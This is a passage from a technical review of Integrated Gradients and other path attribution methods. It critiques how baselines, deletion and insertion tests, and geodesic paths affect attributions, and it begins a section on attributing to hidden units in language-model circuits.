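The baseline comparison covers IG, guided IG and a new method, spectral IG. Guided IG first changes the pixels where the network's gradient is smallest. For each colour channel, spectral IG treats the difference between image and baseline as a table of numbers and uses singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns. The path adds these patterns from largest to smallest, so the image develops from a coarse layout to fine detail. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020)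 had already computed gradients along a similar sequence of images.

The path follows this order because networks are sensitive to fine texture. A straight path introduces that texture from the first step, when the slopes it causes may have little to do with the object. Kim and colleagues prove that the first k patterns approximate the full difference as closely as any table of the same complexity. They acknowledge that this property justifies how the path is built but does not make the attributions more faithful to the network.

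| Method | Black baseline | Mean image | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Guided IG scores almost 0.10 higher than IG with a black baseline, but lower than IG with a blurred one. With the mean image as the baseline, guided IG has the highest score of all, although its lead of 0.007 over spectral IG is too small to mean much in a test on 500 photographs and one network.

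Replacing IG's black baseline with a blurred one raises its score by 0.147, while keeping the black baseline and switching to the guided path raises it by only 0.098. The gap between the best and worst method is 0.189 with a black baseline and 0.025 with a blurred one. Kim and colleagues correctly conclude that spectral IG is the least sensitive to the baseline of these three methods. But much of a new path's improvement over the straight line also seems to come from compensating for a poor baseline.

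The same problem affects comparisons between methods with different baselines. In the main experiment, IG, guided IG and spectral IG start from black, but the older Blur IG starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Blur IG scores 0.312 with ResNet18 on ImageNet, about twice IG's score. A straight line from a blurred copy scores 0.304 in the baseline comparison, so most of Blur IG's lead may come from its starting point rather than its path.

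### Tests with a baseline of their own

Deletion has to replace a deleted pixel with something, and insertion has to start from some image, so both tests also need a baseline. This can make the evaluation circular. Suppose we test the two-pixel whale by turning deleted pixels black. Deleting the white patch lowers the score from 6 to 5, and deleting the black back changes nothing, so the best ranking puts the patch first, as IG with a black baseline does. If we turn deleted pixels white instead, deleting the back lowers the score from 6 to 2 and deleting the patch changes nothing, so IG with a white baseline has the best ranking.

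For every linear function, replacing feature i with a fixed value cᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), which is the feature's IG attribution from the baseline c. Filling in deleted pixels with the values of a particular baseline therefore favours IG computed from that baseline.

Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of this in a real network. They computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced the most highly attributed pixels with either mean or blurred values. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test blurred the pixels. They wondered whether uniform noise would do even better in a test that used uniform noise, but did not try it. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes a new baseline and uses it in the deletion test that evaluates it.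 A good result in such a test may partly reflect the match between the baseline and the test.

Picard and colleagues ran a much larger study of the tests themselves. They evaluated a range of attribution methods on the ResNet50 classifier, using 11 ways of filling in pixels and 14,000 explanations in total. The fills included single values, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only part of the original's frequency content. The ranking of the methods under deletion changed greatly with the fill, so an author could make a preferred method look better by choosing the fill.

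They also proved that the problem exists for linear models. If deletion sets features to zero, the best ranking follows wᵢxᵢ, the attribution that IG gives from a zero baseline. If deletion instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value, so the best ranking depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients, which rank the largest weight first, are optimal in this case. This has the sign wrong. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the reverse order gives the lowest deletion score. But they are still right on the main point, that the best ranking of the same features in the same model depends on the deletion method.

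Insertion gave more stable rankings for ResNet50, but worryingly, this is because it starts from an image made entirely of fill and gets about 80% of its score from images unlike the training data. Most of the deletion score comes from more realistic images. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly bring the network back to familiar images.

Subtracting one score from the other does not remove the dependence on the fill. Kim and colleagues say that DiffID cancels the biases that come from altering images, but Picard and colleagues tested the same difference, which they call Symmetric Relevance Gain, with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods and found that the rankings still depended on the fill. The DiffID scores for the three baselines therefore hold only for the fill that produced them.

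A good fill would remove the information in a region and leave a realistic image. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the network's outputs fell, and realism by how close the network's activation for the altered image was to the nearest activation for a training image. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also produced less realistic images. Filling the region with a generative model does not avoid this trade-off. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Deletion removes the snow first, and the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow, so the information the network relies on is still there.

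Picard and colleagues propose finding a separate fill image for each network, one with natural-looking frequencies that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This gives a better compromise between removing information and looking realistic, and the images for nine networks look very different from one another. But using zero in a hidden layer as the baseline is still a convention, just as using zero for pixels is.

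Judging attributions by how the maps look can also mislead. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct answer. Their network relied heavily on that corner. Expected gradients, a method that averages over many baselines, highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector produced a map that looked more sensible to people.

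The ROAR test removes the pixels an attribution method ranks as most important from both the training and test images, then retrains the network so that it learns to ignore the fill. When Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on small photographs, spectral IG caused the largest fall in accuracy. This is some evidence for spectral IG, and it does not depend on how an existing network reacts to strange images. But retraining changes the network under study. If the original network uses only one of two strongly correlated features, a method that correctly identifies that feature would do badly in ROAR, because the retrained network can use the other one.

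### Baselines designed for a particular question

An attribution computed from a baseline explains why the network gives the input a higher score than the baseline. Several recent methods choose or construct the baseline more carefully than by picking a colour, but they all still depend on a choice by the analyst.

| Baseline | Why is the score higher than for ... | What the analyst still chooses |
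|---|---|---|
| Samples from a dataset | typical images in the dataset? | The dataset |
| Samples with a neutral prediction | inputs on which the network is undecided? | What counts as neutral and how to sample it |
| A counterfactual | a realistic version of the same input without the feature of interest? | The model that generates it |
| An "unlearned" image | a nearby image that the network treats as if it had partly forgotten this one? | How much to forget and how far to move |
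| The nearest point on the decision boundary | the most similar input on which the network is undecided? | The measure of distance and the range of realistic inputs |

Expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues credit to Erion and colleagues, uses samples from a dataset. It draws a baseline x′ from a distribution D, picks a random point on the straight line from x′ to x, and multiplies the slope there by the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of

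attribution to feature i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)),

where α is uniform between 0 and 1. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over D. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than IG to get close to this total.

When attributions are averaged over many baselines, no single colour gets zero attribution by design. For a linear function, however, the average is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the mean of feature i, which is the same as IG from the mean image, so a pixel of exactly average brightness still gets zero. In the whale example, a dataset of equal numbers of all-black and all-white images gives attributions of 2 and 0.5, the same as a mid-grey baseline. Averaging can give a different result from a single mean-image baseline only if the network is not linear.

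Choosing a distribution of baselines also involves assumptions. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) averages IG over several noise baselines and finds cleaner maps, but suggests that a baseline which suits all inputs and stays close to the data may not exist. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that noise treats neighbouring pixels as independent, although in photographs they are strongly correlated. If this assumption is why maps from noise-based methods look smooth, as they think it may be, the smoothness is not evidence about the network.

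An analyst can also average only over baselines with a neutral prediction. In a two-class problem where each baseline has a predicted probability of 0.5, the attributions add up to the input's predicted probability minus 0.5. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried something similar for medical images in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They call a baseline neutral for a disease if the model's output for the disease class is near zero, and one of their methods averages over 50 randomly chosen scans of the normal class.

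The study used recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, chest X-rays and brain scans, each with a mask marking the diseased region. One measure was how well high attributions pick out the pixels inside the mask, with 1 as a perfect score. Averaging over 50 random training images as baselines gave scores of 0.22, 0.12 and 0.35 for the three datasets, and averaging over 50 normal images gave 0.24, 0.12 and 0.37. Using only normal images therefore helped little, perhaps because the average still compares a patient with other people's anatomy.

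Geiger and colleagues get larger gains from counterfactual baselines, which are artificial images of how the same patient's scan would look without the disease. They require a baseline to be neutral for the disease class, realistic and close to the input. A black image can fail badly when the sign of disease is something missing. In the pressure recordings, disease can appear as the absence of normal pressure patterns, and a baseline of zeros gives no attribution to the low values that show it.

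They generate counterfactuals in two ways. One compresses the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier rates the scan as healthy, and converts it back into an image. The other adds noise to the scan and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to reconstruct it as a healthy scan. A single counterfactual from the first method scored 0.32, 0.13 and 0.45, compared with 0.19, 0.12 and 0.39 for a baseline of zeros. The diffusion model's scores were 0.23, 0.15 and 0.44. On the pressure recordings, the two generative models' scores differed by 0.09, about as much as many of the differences between baselines.

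Subtracting the counterfactual from the scan works much worse than using it as a baseline, except by this measure on the pressure recordings. IG weights each difference by the network's sensitivity, which reduces the effect of accidental changes that the generative model makes elsewhere in the image. Changing the baseline helped in this experiment, but Guided IG from a baseline of zeros gave the same scores as ordinary IG to two decimal places on all three datasets.

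Even with the best counterfactuals, most of the attribution still lies outside the mask: 72% on the pressure recordings, 85% on the X-rays and 60% on the brain scans. The masks also mark the diseased area, which may not be the area the network uses. Geiger and colleagues tested this by taking an attribution map from a baseline of zeros and erasing everything outside the mask. The resulting map did not do well in deletion tests on any dataset. They could not tell whether the classifier uses information outside the mask or the altered images disrupted its predictions, so they did not treat these tests as a measure of faithfulness. Their results support using counterfactuals to produce medically plausible maps, but are weaker evidence about how the network classifies images.

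Choi and colleagues derive the baseline from the classifier itself, without a separate generative model. Their method, UNI, changes the network's weights by one step in the direction that makes it worse at classifying the image. It then searches near the image for an input whose outputs from the original network match the altered network's outputs for the image. UNI uses this input as the baseline for ordinary IG.

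The network's confidence in the class should rise steadily along a path from a neutral baseline. Across six networks, the correlation between progress along the path and confidence was 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI and 0.28 to 0.88 for IG. UNI also had the highest insertion score on every network (0.64 against 0.26 for IG on ResNet18, for example) and a lower deletion score than IG on all six. These tests have the problems that Picard and colleagues describe. UNI's attributions were also more stable when Choi and colleagues altered images to disrupt the attributions. However, the published stability figures for two very different networks are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

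The search can move at most a distance of 0.25 from the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, this would allow an average change of less than 0.001 per value, too small for a person to notice. So the baseline may lack the features that the network uses while still looking like the original picture. Pixels that the search leaves unchanged get zero attribution, as black pixels do with a black baseline. The analyst also has to justify the distance and the size of the unlearning step.

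Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, look for a baseline on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives both classes a probability of 0.5. Their algorithm starts from a data point and moves towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5. If it crosses the boundary, it turns back towards an example of the first class. The analyst collects many boundary points and uses the one closest to the input as the baseline. Morasso and colleagues argue that a path from a more distant point may cross the boundary several times, and the slopes at those crossings would distort the attributions.

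The algorithm was tested only on artificial data with two classes, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels were informative. On the two datasets with two features, the boundary points it found matched those from an exact method. This shows that the search works, but not that the resulting explanations are better. Extending the algorithm to a classifier with 1,000 classes would also require the analyst to choose which other class to compare with.

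Choosing the nearest boundary point as the baseline also makes the attributions depend on units. Suppose a network's score is 3x₁ + 2x₂ plus a constant, with both features in metres. The shortest path from the boundary to the input changes the features in proportion to their slopes, 3 to 2. Each attribution is a slope times a change, so their ratio is 9 to 4. If we measure x₁ in centimetres instead, its slope becomes 0.03, and the ratio becomes 0.0009 to 4. Almost all the attribution moves to x₂, although the network computes the same score from the same physical quantities. IG itself satisfies affine scale invariance, but the baseline has moved because the nearest boundary point depends on how the analyst measures distance.

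## Two geodesic replacements for the straight path

Two methods replace the straight path with a geodesic whose metric comes from a neural network. Manifold IG uses a network that generates images, to keep the path among realistic images. Geodesic IG uses the classifier's gradient, to avoid regions where the output changes steeply.

### Manifold IG and its image generator

The straight path between two photographs passes through blends of the two, like double exposures, that resemble no training image. If the baseline is black, the path passes through dimmed copies of the photograph in which all pixels brighten in proportion, as if they were independent of one another. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) look for a path on which every intermediate image is plausible.

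They train a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image of 110,592 numbers into a code of 9,216, and its decoder network g turns a code back into an image. A path through the codes then gives a path through images that the decoder can produce.

The metric measures a step in the code by how much the image changes. If δ is a small step and J_g is the table of the decoder's partial derivatives, the image changes by J_gδ, so

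length of the step = √(δᵀ J_gᵀ J_g δ).

This is the ordinary distance between the two decoded images. The straight path is like a tunnel through the Earth, while the geodesic is like a flight route, which has to follow the Earth's surface even though we measure it in ordinary kilometres.

To approximate the geodesic, Zaher and colleagues represent the path by codes z₀, …, z_T. They fix the two end codes, place the others on the straight line between them, and then move these by gradient descent to reduce the energy

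E = (T/2) · Σ ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖².

Because the distances are squared, minimizing them favours a short path with steps of equal length. The printed gradient lacks a minus sign, so following it literally would lengthen the path. The last step, as usual, is to add up the classifier's slopes along the decoded images.

The analyst partly decides which images count as "realistic". The decoder couldn't reproduce plain black or white images, so Zaher and colleagues added some to its training data to use them as baselines. They also trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original photographs. The attributions sum to the difference in output between two reconstructions, and any detail the autoencoder loses is missing from the explanation.

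On photographs of pets, the largest change in the attributions under small changes to the image fell from 0.87 for IG to 0.17 for manifold IG. Infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict the effect of altering the image, fell from 7.65 to 1.86. The improvements were similar on photographs of flowers. Zaher and colleagues also altered images imperceptibly to make IG's attribution map resemble that of an unrelated image. Across three classifiers and both datasets, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.35 to 0.48 for IG and 0.71 to 0.91 for manifold IG.

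It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the geodesic. The attack targeted IG's straight path, so the result does not show how manifold IG would fare against an attack designed for it. An autoencoder also removes noise, and may erase part of the alteration before the path begins. A straight path between the same two codes would control for this, but Zaher and colleagues include it only in their example images, not in their measurements. In one example, the straight path gives nearly the same map as the geodesic. They attribute this to the space of codes being almost flat there.

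### Four paths for gene splicing

*Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) introduced the straight path between codes and compared it with three other paths on a genetics problem. When a cell copies a gene, it cuts the copy into segments and joins some of them together. One tissue may include a segment, called an exon, that another tissue skips. The paper's network predicts whether a tissue includes or skips an exon from 1,357 features of the surrounding genetic sequence, which the paper combines into 781 related groups.

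Enhanced IG can use a straight path or a path through neighbours, in either the input space or the space of codes. For a path through neighbours, the analyst links each training example to its nearest neighbours and finds the shortest chain of links from baseline to input. If the path is in the space of codes, the decoder maps it to the input space, and short straight segments connect the decoded path to the real baseline and input. Manifold IG has no such segments, so its attributions explain reconstructions.

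Jha and colleagues counted the feature groups that received significantly larger attributions for exons with brain-specific splicing than for randomly chosen exons. With a baseline of all zeros, the counts were

- 0 for the straight path in input space, which is ordinary IG,
- 488 for neighbours in input space,
- 85 for the straight path between codes,
- 24 for neighbours in the space of codes.

This baseline represents an exon of length zero, which doesn't exist. The path mattered much less when Jha and colleagues used a biologically meaningful baseline instead, made up of typical examples of exons that every tissue includes. The straight path in input space then found 621 significant groups, and the other three paths found similar numbers. With an intermediate baseline, the image of the all-zero code under the decoder, the straight path found 73 groups and the others found 354 to 534. As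 with the black image, a better path helped most when the baseline was poor.

Jha and colleagues point out that a higher count is not necessarily better, because nobody knows the true list of relevant features. They therefore trained new networks on the selected features alone. These networks predicted with similar accuracy for every combination of path and baseline that had found more than about 70 to 100 groups, so the difference between 354 and 621 has little practical meaning. Ordinary IG's count of zero is a real failure, however, because many of the features are known to regulate splicing in the brain.

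### What geodesic IG's metric measures

Neither the decoder's metric nor the distance between neighbours takes the classifier into account. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, build their metric from the classifier's gradient. For a small step δ, the output F changes by approximately ∇F · δ, where ∇F is the gradient, and they define

length of the step = |∇F · δ|.

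In matrix form this is JᵀJ, as for manifold IG, but J now contains the derivatives of the classifier's single output instead of those of the decoder.

The definition does not support Salek and Enguehard's inference that a geodesic avoids steep regions as much as possible. Under this metric, the length of a path is the total amount by which F rises and falls along it, known as its total variation. If F is the height of a landscape, a 100-metre cliff adds as much length as a gentle ramp that rises 100 metres, and walking along a contour adds none. No path between x′ and x can be shorter than |F(x) − F(x′)|, and every path along which F never reverses direction has exactly this length. All such paths are therefore geodesics, and there are usually infinitely many of them, with different attributions.

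Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the metric is degenerate, meaning that some steps have length zero, and that geodesics are not unique in flat regions. But zero-length steps exist everywhere, because at each point a network with n inputs has at least n − 1 independent directions in which F does not change to first order.

Their algorithm uses a different metric, though they don't say so. To compute the distance between two nearby points, they replace |∇F · δ| with ‖∇F‖ · ‖δ‖, the steepness of the ground times the ordinary length of the step. The two are equal only if the step points straight up or down the slope. Under the new metric, each metre walked adds length in proportion to the steepness of the ground, even along a contour. They intended geodesics to go round steep regions, and this metric does favour such paths.

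### The no-cancellation theorem

Completeness allows attributions of 10 and −9 when the output rises by 1. Salek and Enguehard regard such offsetting as a flaw and introduce an axiom against it, No-Cancellation Completeness:

Σ |attribution to feature i| = |F(x) − F(x′)|.

For a complete method, this holds exactly when no two attributions have opposite signs. According to their Theorem 1, a smooth path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic under the metric |∇F · δ|, provided that F is continuously differentiable and its gradient vanishes at most at isolated points of the path. Some simple linear functions are counterexamples to both directions of the theorem.

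For F = 2x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), every path gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂ because F is linear. F rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight path, so that path has the minimum length of 1 and is a geodesic. But the absolute attributions sum to 3 on every path, and the axiom requires 1, so no path method can satisfy it for this function.

With F = x₁ + x₂ and the same endpoints, a path could follow the diagonal to (2, 2) and then turn back to (1, 1). The attributions are 1 and 1, which sum to 2, the change in F, so nothing cancels. But F rises to 4 before falling back to 2. The path has a length of 6, three times the minimum, and is not a geodesic.

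Changing the metric does not make the theorem true. With the algorithm's metric, the straight line is the only shortest path in both examples, because a linear function is equally steep everywhere. The same happens after adding a small multiple of the flat metric, which Salek and Enguehard suggest as a remedy for steps of zero length. In the first example, the straight line still gives 2 and −1.

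The proof in Salek and Enguehard's appendix relies on the false claim that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient. If it did, each feature's contribution at each moment would be the square of its slope times a factor shared by all features, and the contributions could not cancel. But in the first example the straight path moves in the direction (1, 1), while the gradient is (2, −1). A path that followed the gradient from (0, 0) would never reach (1, 1). They derive the claim from the standard geodesic equation, which requires the inverse of the metric, but a metric that assigns length zero to some steps has no inverse.

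The proof of the converse correctly concludes that the attributions have the same sign. The next step wrongly treats this as meaning that each feature's contribution keeps that sign along the whole path. In the second example, each feature contributes 2 on the way out and −1 on the way back, so its total is positive even though its integrand is sometimes negative. It is also wrong to conclude that a path moves parallel to the gradient whenever the contributions keep a constant sign. If x₁ rises first and x₂ afterwards, no contribution to x₁ + x₂ is ever negative, but the path never moves along the diagonal, which is the direction of the gradient.

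If no feature ever contributes against the overall change in F along a path, then F changes in only one direction, so the path is a geodesic under the original metric and the axiom holds. This doesn't make the two properties equivalent, and for many functions no path meets the condition.

The axiom is also questionable as a goal. In the function 2x₁ − x₂, x₂ lowers the output, and an explanation that hid this would be wrong. Salek and Enguehard compare the axiom to a ledger without hidden offsetting transactions, but a shop that takes in $2 and spends $1 should show both amounts in its accounts, even though its profit is $1.

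### How geodesic IG finds its paths

For problems with few features, Salek and Enguehard sample points between and around the baseline and the input, and link each to its nearest neighbours, as Enhanced IG does. Each link's length is its ordinary length times the average steepness along it. They then use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, to find the shortest chain. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that shortest paths in a graph need not be unique. Ties or near-ties are likely here because links across flat regions have almost zero length.

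The formula Salek and Enguehard print for attributions along this chain multiplies a feature's total change by the sum of its average slopes on all the links. It should multiply the average slope on each link by the feature's change on that link and add the products. For a linear function and a chain of five links, the printed formula gives five times the correct attribution. It also gives zero to any pixel that is black in both the baseline and the input, yet they show a map in which geodesic IG highlights black jet aircraft from a black baseline. The printed formula is therefore probably not the one they ran. Their general definition of path attributions is correct and allows such a map if the path brightens the pixels and later darkens them. However, attributions from such a detour depend on how far the path strays, as with the loops round the unit square.

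Images have too many dimensions for this approach, because covering the space would take far too many points. Salek and Enguehard instead start with points on the straight path and move them to reduce an energy, printed as

E = Σ [distance of point i from its original position − β · steepness at point i],

where β is a positive number. They describe the steepness term as a penalty that pushes the path away from steep regions. With a minus sign it does the opposite, since a steeper position lowers the energy. A plus sign would match the description, so this may be a misprint, but an implementation that copies the formula would seek out the regions that the method is supposed to avoid.

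They minimise the energy by stochastic variational inference. They treat low-energy paths as more probable, describe each point's deviation from the straight path by a normal distribution, and adjust the means and spreads to match, with the means giving the new path. Even with the sign corrected, the energy measures distance from the straight path rather than the length of the new one, so its minimum isn't a geodesic under either metric. Salek and Enguehard call these paths heuristic approximations.

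### What the experiments show

Their first test uses the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, and a small network that tells the crescents apart. They add up the absolute attributions for each point, take the half of the points with the largest totals, and compute the share of these that the network assigns to the upper crescent. They call this share purity and report the area under the curve of purity against noise in the data, for noise levels from 0.05 to 0.65. A perfect method would score 0.6.

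The second test uses 100 images from Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, and a large image classifier called ConvNext. It masks between 1% and 65% of the pixels, starting with those that have the largest absolute attributions, and records the average fall in the predicted probability, called comprehensiveness.

| Method | Half-moons, area under purity curve | Pascal VOC, comprehensiveness | Seconds per image |
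|---|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 0.299 | 0.16 | – |
| IG | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Guided IG | 0.361 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.470 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 0.520 | 0.19 | 30 |
| Geodesic IG, nearest neighbours | 0.531 | – | – |
| Geodesic IG, variational | 0.504 | 0.27 | 840 |

Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how the output changes, comes within 0.011 of the best result on the half-moons without using a path. The variational method, the only version that works for images, scores lower than occlusion there.

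Purity also favours methods without cancellation by design. If nothing cancels, the absolute attributions of a point sum to the difference between its output and the baseline's, so ranking points by this sum ranks them by the network's output. By completeness, any path method would give the same ranking if one summed the attributions before taking the absolute value. The test therefore measures how often attributions have opposite signs, and provides little evidence about whether they should.

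Salek and Enguehard argue that in this example each feature should be equally important for all points within a crescent, because the network's output is nearly constant there. But attributions explain a change from a baseline. Suppose two points on a plateau have the same output, but one lies directly above the baseline and the other directly to the right of the baseline. The first differs from the baseline only in the vertical feature and the second only in the horizontal feature, so it is reasonable to give them different attributions.

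The comparison with Enhanced IG is more informative about the path. Both methods search a graph of 15 nearest neighbours, but only geodesic IG takes steepness into account, which raises the score from 0.470 to 0.531. Avoiding steep regions therefore reduces cancellation on this dataset.

The results on photographs are better evidence that the method is useful, because masking pixels does not directly reward a lack of cancellation. A second measure, based on the log-odds of the class after masking, also favours geodesic IG (1.44 against 1.25 for IG). Salek and Enguehard argue that these differences are large enough to be meaningful for 100 images, but they give no confidence intervals, and the averages alone are not enough to judge this. They used one dataset and one network, and had too little computing power to tune the method. The ranking may also depend on what replaces the masked pixels,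 as it does in deletion tests.

On these images, the variational paths seem to identify pixels that matter more to the classifier than those IG identifies, but they take 840 times as much computation. This doesn't support the theorem, which is false, or geodesics in particular, since the paths are not geodesics. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) tests separately whether its paths are short and whether deleting highly attributed pixels affects the score. Salek and Enguehard report only the second kind of test for photographs. A comparison with random detours of similar size would help show whether the scores improved because the paths avoid steep regions.

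### Low slopes first or high slopes first

Guided IG is also meant to avoid misleading slopes, but it allows for genuine negative effects. *Guided Integrated Gradients* defines the ideal path as the one that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all features' contributions at every point along it. For 2x₁ − x₂, the minimum is 3, the sum of the absolute values of the real effects, 2 and −1. The no-cancellation axiom would require a total of 1, which no path can achieve.

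Finding the ideal path would require knowing the slopes everywhere, so guided IG chooses greedily at each step. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, it moves the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes. Since pixels only move towards their final values, their changes add up to the same total as on the straight path. Guided IG's path, like every other path without reversals, is therefore also a geodesic under the "city-block" metric, which adds up the changes in all coordinates. Under the flat metric, guided IG's path can be up to √n times as long as the straight path for n features.

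These detours can be harmful. One test in the paper measures how well high attributions match regions marked by people, with 1 as a perfect score. On ImageNet, with a black baseline and the Inception classifier, guided IG scores 0.712 and IG 0.655. On 165 retina scans, however, guided IG scores 0.619 and IG 0.833. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raises guided IG's retina score to 0.863 but lowers its ImageNet score to 0.696, so the best amount of freedom for the path depends on the data. The baseline also matters. On another set of photographs, averaging over two random baselines instead of using a black one cuts guided IG's lead over IG from 0.073 to 0.007.

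Another test follows a path from an image through two random points and back to the image. The paper argues that the correct attributions for such a loop are zero, because following it in reverse would cancel them. Guided IG's mean squared error is about a fifth to a quarter of IG's. But a method that keeps contributions small will score well even if it divides them incorrectly.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, recommend nearly the opposite order to guided IG, which leaves pixels with large slopes until last. Their method, SAMP, first changes the pixels with the largest product of slope and remaining change. Under their "Concentration Principle", the best path is the one whose attributions have the largest variance, so that a few features get most of the credit. For three features, attributions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are better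 by this standard than 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

Concentrated attributions make a clear picture, but they can misrepresent a network that uses many features together. For the product x₁·x₂, raising one feature at a time gives attributions of 0 and 1, while the straight path gives 1/2 each. The principle ranks the first result higher, although the two features play identical roles, and it ranks giving everything to x₁ the same as giving everything to x₂. Zhang and colleagues reply that the axioms of path methods prevent a blind pursuit of variance, and they show sensible results for a model that counts blue pixels. But a count is a sum of separate contributions from each pixel, so every path gives the same attributions and the example cannot reveal the problem.

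SAMP scores very well on insertion and deletion. On 100 ImageNet photographs, its improved version reaches 1.116 on insertion, against 0.725 for IG and 0.699 for guided IG. These scores are relative to the output for the complete image, so they can exceed 1. However, SAMP's search closely resembles the insertion test, because it builds the path by repeatedly adding the pixels expected to raise the output most. Zhang and colleagues normally combine a path from the baseline to the image with one in the opposite direction. Using only the path towards the image raises the insertion score to 1.330. Using only the path towards the baseline gives the best deletion score, 0.108, but only 0.659 on insertion.

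They also varied the baseline for the path that adds pixels, but kept black for the path that removes them. The results below are for smaller steps than in the main comparison.

| Baseline for adding pixels | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.779 | 0.254 |
| White | 0.743 | 0.272 |
| Uniform noise | 0.681 | 0.257 |
| Gaussian | 1.130 | 0.218 |

The main text describes the Gaussian baseline as random noise, but the appendix describes it as a blurred image, the starting point of the insertion test. Zhang and colleagues say SAMP does best when its baselines match those of the tests. With a black baseline in both directions, SAMP's insertion score is only 0.054 above IG's score in the main comparison, and its deletion score is worse than IG's 0.197. The choice of baseline therefore accounts for much of the advantage that Zhang and colleagues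 attribute to the path.

### A geodesic between predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) moves both the baseline and the geodesic from images to predictions. Its baseline is the prediction that gives every class the same probability. It measures the distance from this baseline to the classifier's actual prediction with the Fisher–Rao metric. This metric is better justified than most because, apart from its overall scale, it is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same under transformations that preserve all the statistical information.

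The geodesic is easy to compute. The square roots of the class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares sum to 1. The shortest path between two such points on the sphere is an arc of a great circle. Squaring the coordinates along this arc gives a sequence of predictions that runs from the actual prediction to the uniform one.

Martino and Tschiatschek still need a path through images that produces these predictions before they can attribute anything to pixels, and many different images produce the same prediction. They measure a small change in the image by its effect on the prediction, which creates the same problem as geodesic IG's metric. With 1,000 classes, at most 999 independent directions affect the prediction, out of 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Steps in the remaining directions have length zero. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore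 add a multiple of the flat metric, as well as terms that favour smooth images and smooth changes. The Fisher–Rao metric determines the sequence of predictions, but these additions determine which images the path passes through, and therefore affect the attributions.

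## Attributing to hidden units in language-model circuits

Researchers who study language models often want attributions for hidden units instead of inputs. They look for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. They can test a component directly by replacing its activation and running the model again, but this takes one run per component. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its components. Computing attributions for all of them takes only a few runs, so researchers use these to decide what belongs in the circuit.

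Path attribution methods usually follow a straight path from a baseline. For hidden units, a full description of the path also includes the layer in which it is straight, because a path that is straight in one layer is usually curved in the next.

### One path, a different curve in every layer

As the input moves along a straight line, the activations of each hidden layer trace a curve. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) uses this curve to extend IG to hidden layers. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = x and h₂ = x². As x moves from 0 to 1, the hidden layer moves along a parabola from (0, 0) to (1, 1), passing through (1/2, 1/4) at x = 1/2. A straight path between the same endpoints would pass through (1/2, 1/2), which no input produces.

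Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the path straight in input space and measure how much of IG's attribution flows through each hidden unit, which they call the unit's conductance. At each step along the path, they multiply the change in each input feature by the slope of the unit with respect to that feature and by the slope of the output with respect to the unit. They add up these products over all steps and features.

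This was slow to compute, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. On a straight path, a feature's total change is also its speed. By the chain rule, adding up speed times slope over all features gives the speed of the hidden unit itself, so

conductance of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dt) dt.

Conductance follows the general formula for path attribution, with hidden units as the features and the curve in the hidden layer as the path. It therefore satisfies completeness, meaning that a layer's conductances sum to the change in output, provided that everything passing from input to output goes through those units. The neurons in one layer of a language model don't meet this condition. Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between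 words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which also carries information past them.

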